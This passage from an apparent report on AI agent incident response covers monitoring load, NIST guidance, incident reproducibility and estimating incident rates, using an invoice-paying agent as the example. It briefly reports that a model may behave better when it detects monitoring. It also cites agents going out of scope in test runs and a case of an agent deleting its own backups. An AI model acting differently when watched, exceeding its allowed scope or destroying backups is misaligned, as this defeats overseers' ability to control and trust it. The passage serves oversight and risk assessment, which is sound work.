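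The number of commands agents request also makes them hard to monitor. Lebanon24 cites research by BeyondTrust in which coding agents handling about 132,000 user requests over four weeks requested about 1.28 million commands. If a monitor wrongly flagged one command in a thousand, staff would face about 46 false alarms a day. Workshop participants were concerned about the cost of keeping people involved, and some researchers doubt that people can keep up at all. Using another model to screen the alerts reduces the work but adds another component to test.

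Detailed monitoring can itself create a risk, since the invoice agent's logs may contain suppliers' home addresses. The company could store the addresses separately and restrict who can look them up, but investigators would need a quick way to see them. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a model may behave better when it detects monitoring. This is one reason to keep limits such as the bank's payment cap no matter how good the agent's record is.

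### Planned changes to incident guidance

NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, covers cybersecurity incidents in general. NIST finalised the guide's third revision in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on how such guidance should change for AI, and NIST published the findings in October as Internal Report 8621.

Traditional responders often isolate an infected computer, but an agent can act through many connected services, so cutting off one machine may not stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted methods that contain an agent based on its permissions. For the invoice agent, this would mean withdrawing its access to the bank, the mailbox and the order database at the same time. An assessor can test whether one command does this or whether staff have to contact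 three administrators.

Participants also warned that incidents may be hard to reproduce. Suppose a particular invoice leads the agent to make a wrong payment in one run out of 200. Investigators would need about 600 repeat runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again, and might never see it if the developer had since replaced the model. Good records of the original run therefore matter more than they do for ordinary software, which usually fails the same way each time.

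Much of that evidence may belong to suppliers. The workshop identified a need for contracts that cover incident notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. The assessor can check the company's contract with the model's developer to see how long the developer keeps records and whether it must hand them over after an incident. If the contract doesn't cover this, the company may be unable to find out why its agent made a payment.

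NIST plans to update SP 800-61, possibly with separate parts for attacks on AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction. Nelson (2026) notes in the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI can be the victim in an incident but can also help an attacker deceive people, for example by improving phishing. NIST may also update its guides to log management and information sharing. MeriTalk reports that the plan sets no deadlines. Until the new guidance appears, a company can use the workshop's findings to look for gaps, but it can't claim to meet an AI-specific version of SP 800-61.

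### Why incident reports don't give a rate

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. The PocketOS case alone justifies testing whether an agent can delete its own backups, however rare such deletions are. To estimate how often a failure happens, an assessor needs to know how many incidents occurred and how much work the agents did, and she usually knows neither.

Even the published incidents are hard to count. TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, while a Mitiga executive counts more than 80. Part of the difference may come from how people count, since one agent attacking three companies could count as one incident or three. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria.

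Disclosure is selective as well. Workshop participants told CAISI that companies have little incentive to report and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party, but the share is probably lower among all incidents, because companies can more easily keep quiet about incidents that stay inside their own systems. A developer with good monitors will find more incidents than one with poor monitors. If one company discloses four incidents and another discloses none, the difference may therefore reflect how hard each looked more than how safe its agents are.

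Two proposals in Congress could reduce this bias. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Another would create a five-member board to investigate major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Calculating an incident rate would also require companies to report how many runs their agents completed.

Lebanon24 reports that an unnamed AI developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. If the evaluations were independent, the 95% interval would be about two to nine incidents per 100,000. UK AISI's agents went out of scope in ten of 122 runs, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. The rates are compatible because AISI ran its agents under conditions that made rule-breaking more likely, while the developer's total may include many evaluations in which an agent had little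 chance to cause trouble. The developer also counted only the incidents it found. Neither rate would reliably predict incidents for an agent that pays invoices.

Industry surveys have the same problem. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to agents. This is a share of companies, so it depends on how much each company uses its agents. If every company ran its agents 1,000 times, an incident rate of about one in 950 runs would produce the 65%. With a million runs each, a rate of about one in 950,000 would be enough. The figure suggests that incidents are common among companies, provided the respondents are typical and agree on what an incident is, but it doesn't show how risky any one agent is.

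Surveys of confidence are weaker evidence still. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but just 26% believed they would be able to gauge the impact within minutes. A company can find out whether it could do so by staging an incident and timing the response. The same article cites a finding by CrowdStrike, another security vendor, that risky behaviour by agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as risky behaviour by people. If the number of agents is growing faster than their risky behaviour, each agent may be becoming less risky.

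The company can better estimate the incident rate for its own invoice agent because it can count both the incidents and the payments. Suppose it finds two control incidents among 30,000 invoices over three months. If tests show that its monitor detects about 90% of staged violations, the corrected estimate is 2.2 incidents, or about one in 13,500 invoices. The estimate is rough, since real incidents may be harder to detect than staged ones and two incidents is a very small sample. But it applies to the company's own agent, with its actual permissions and suppliers, and the company can update it every month.
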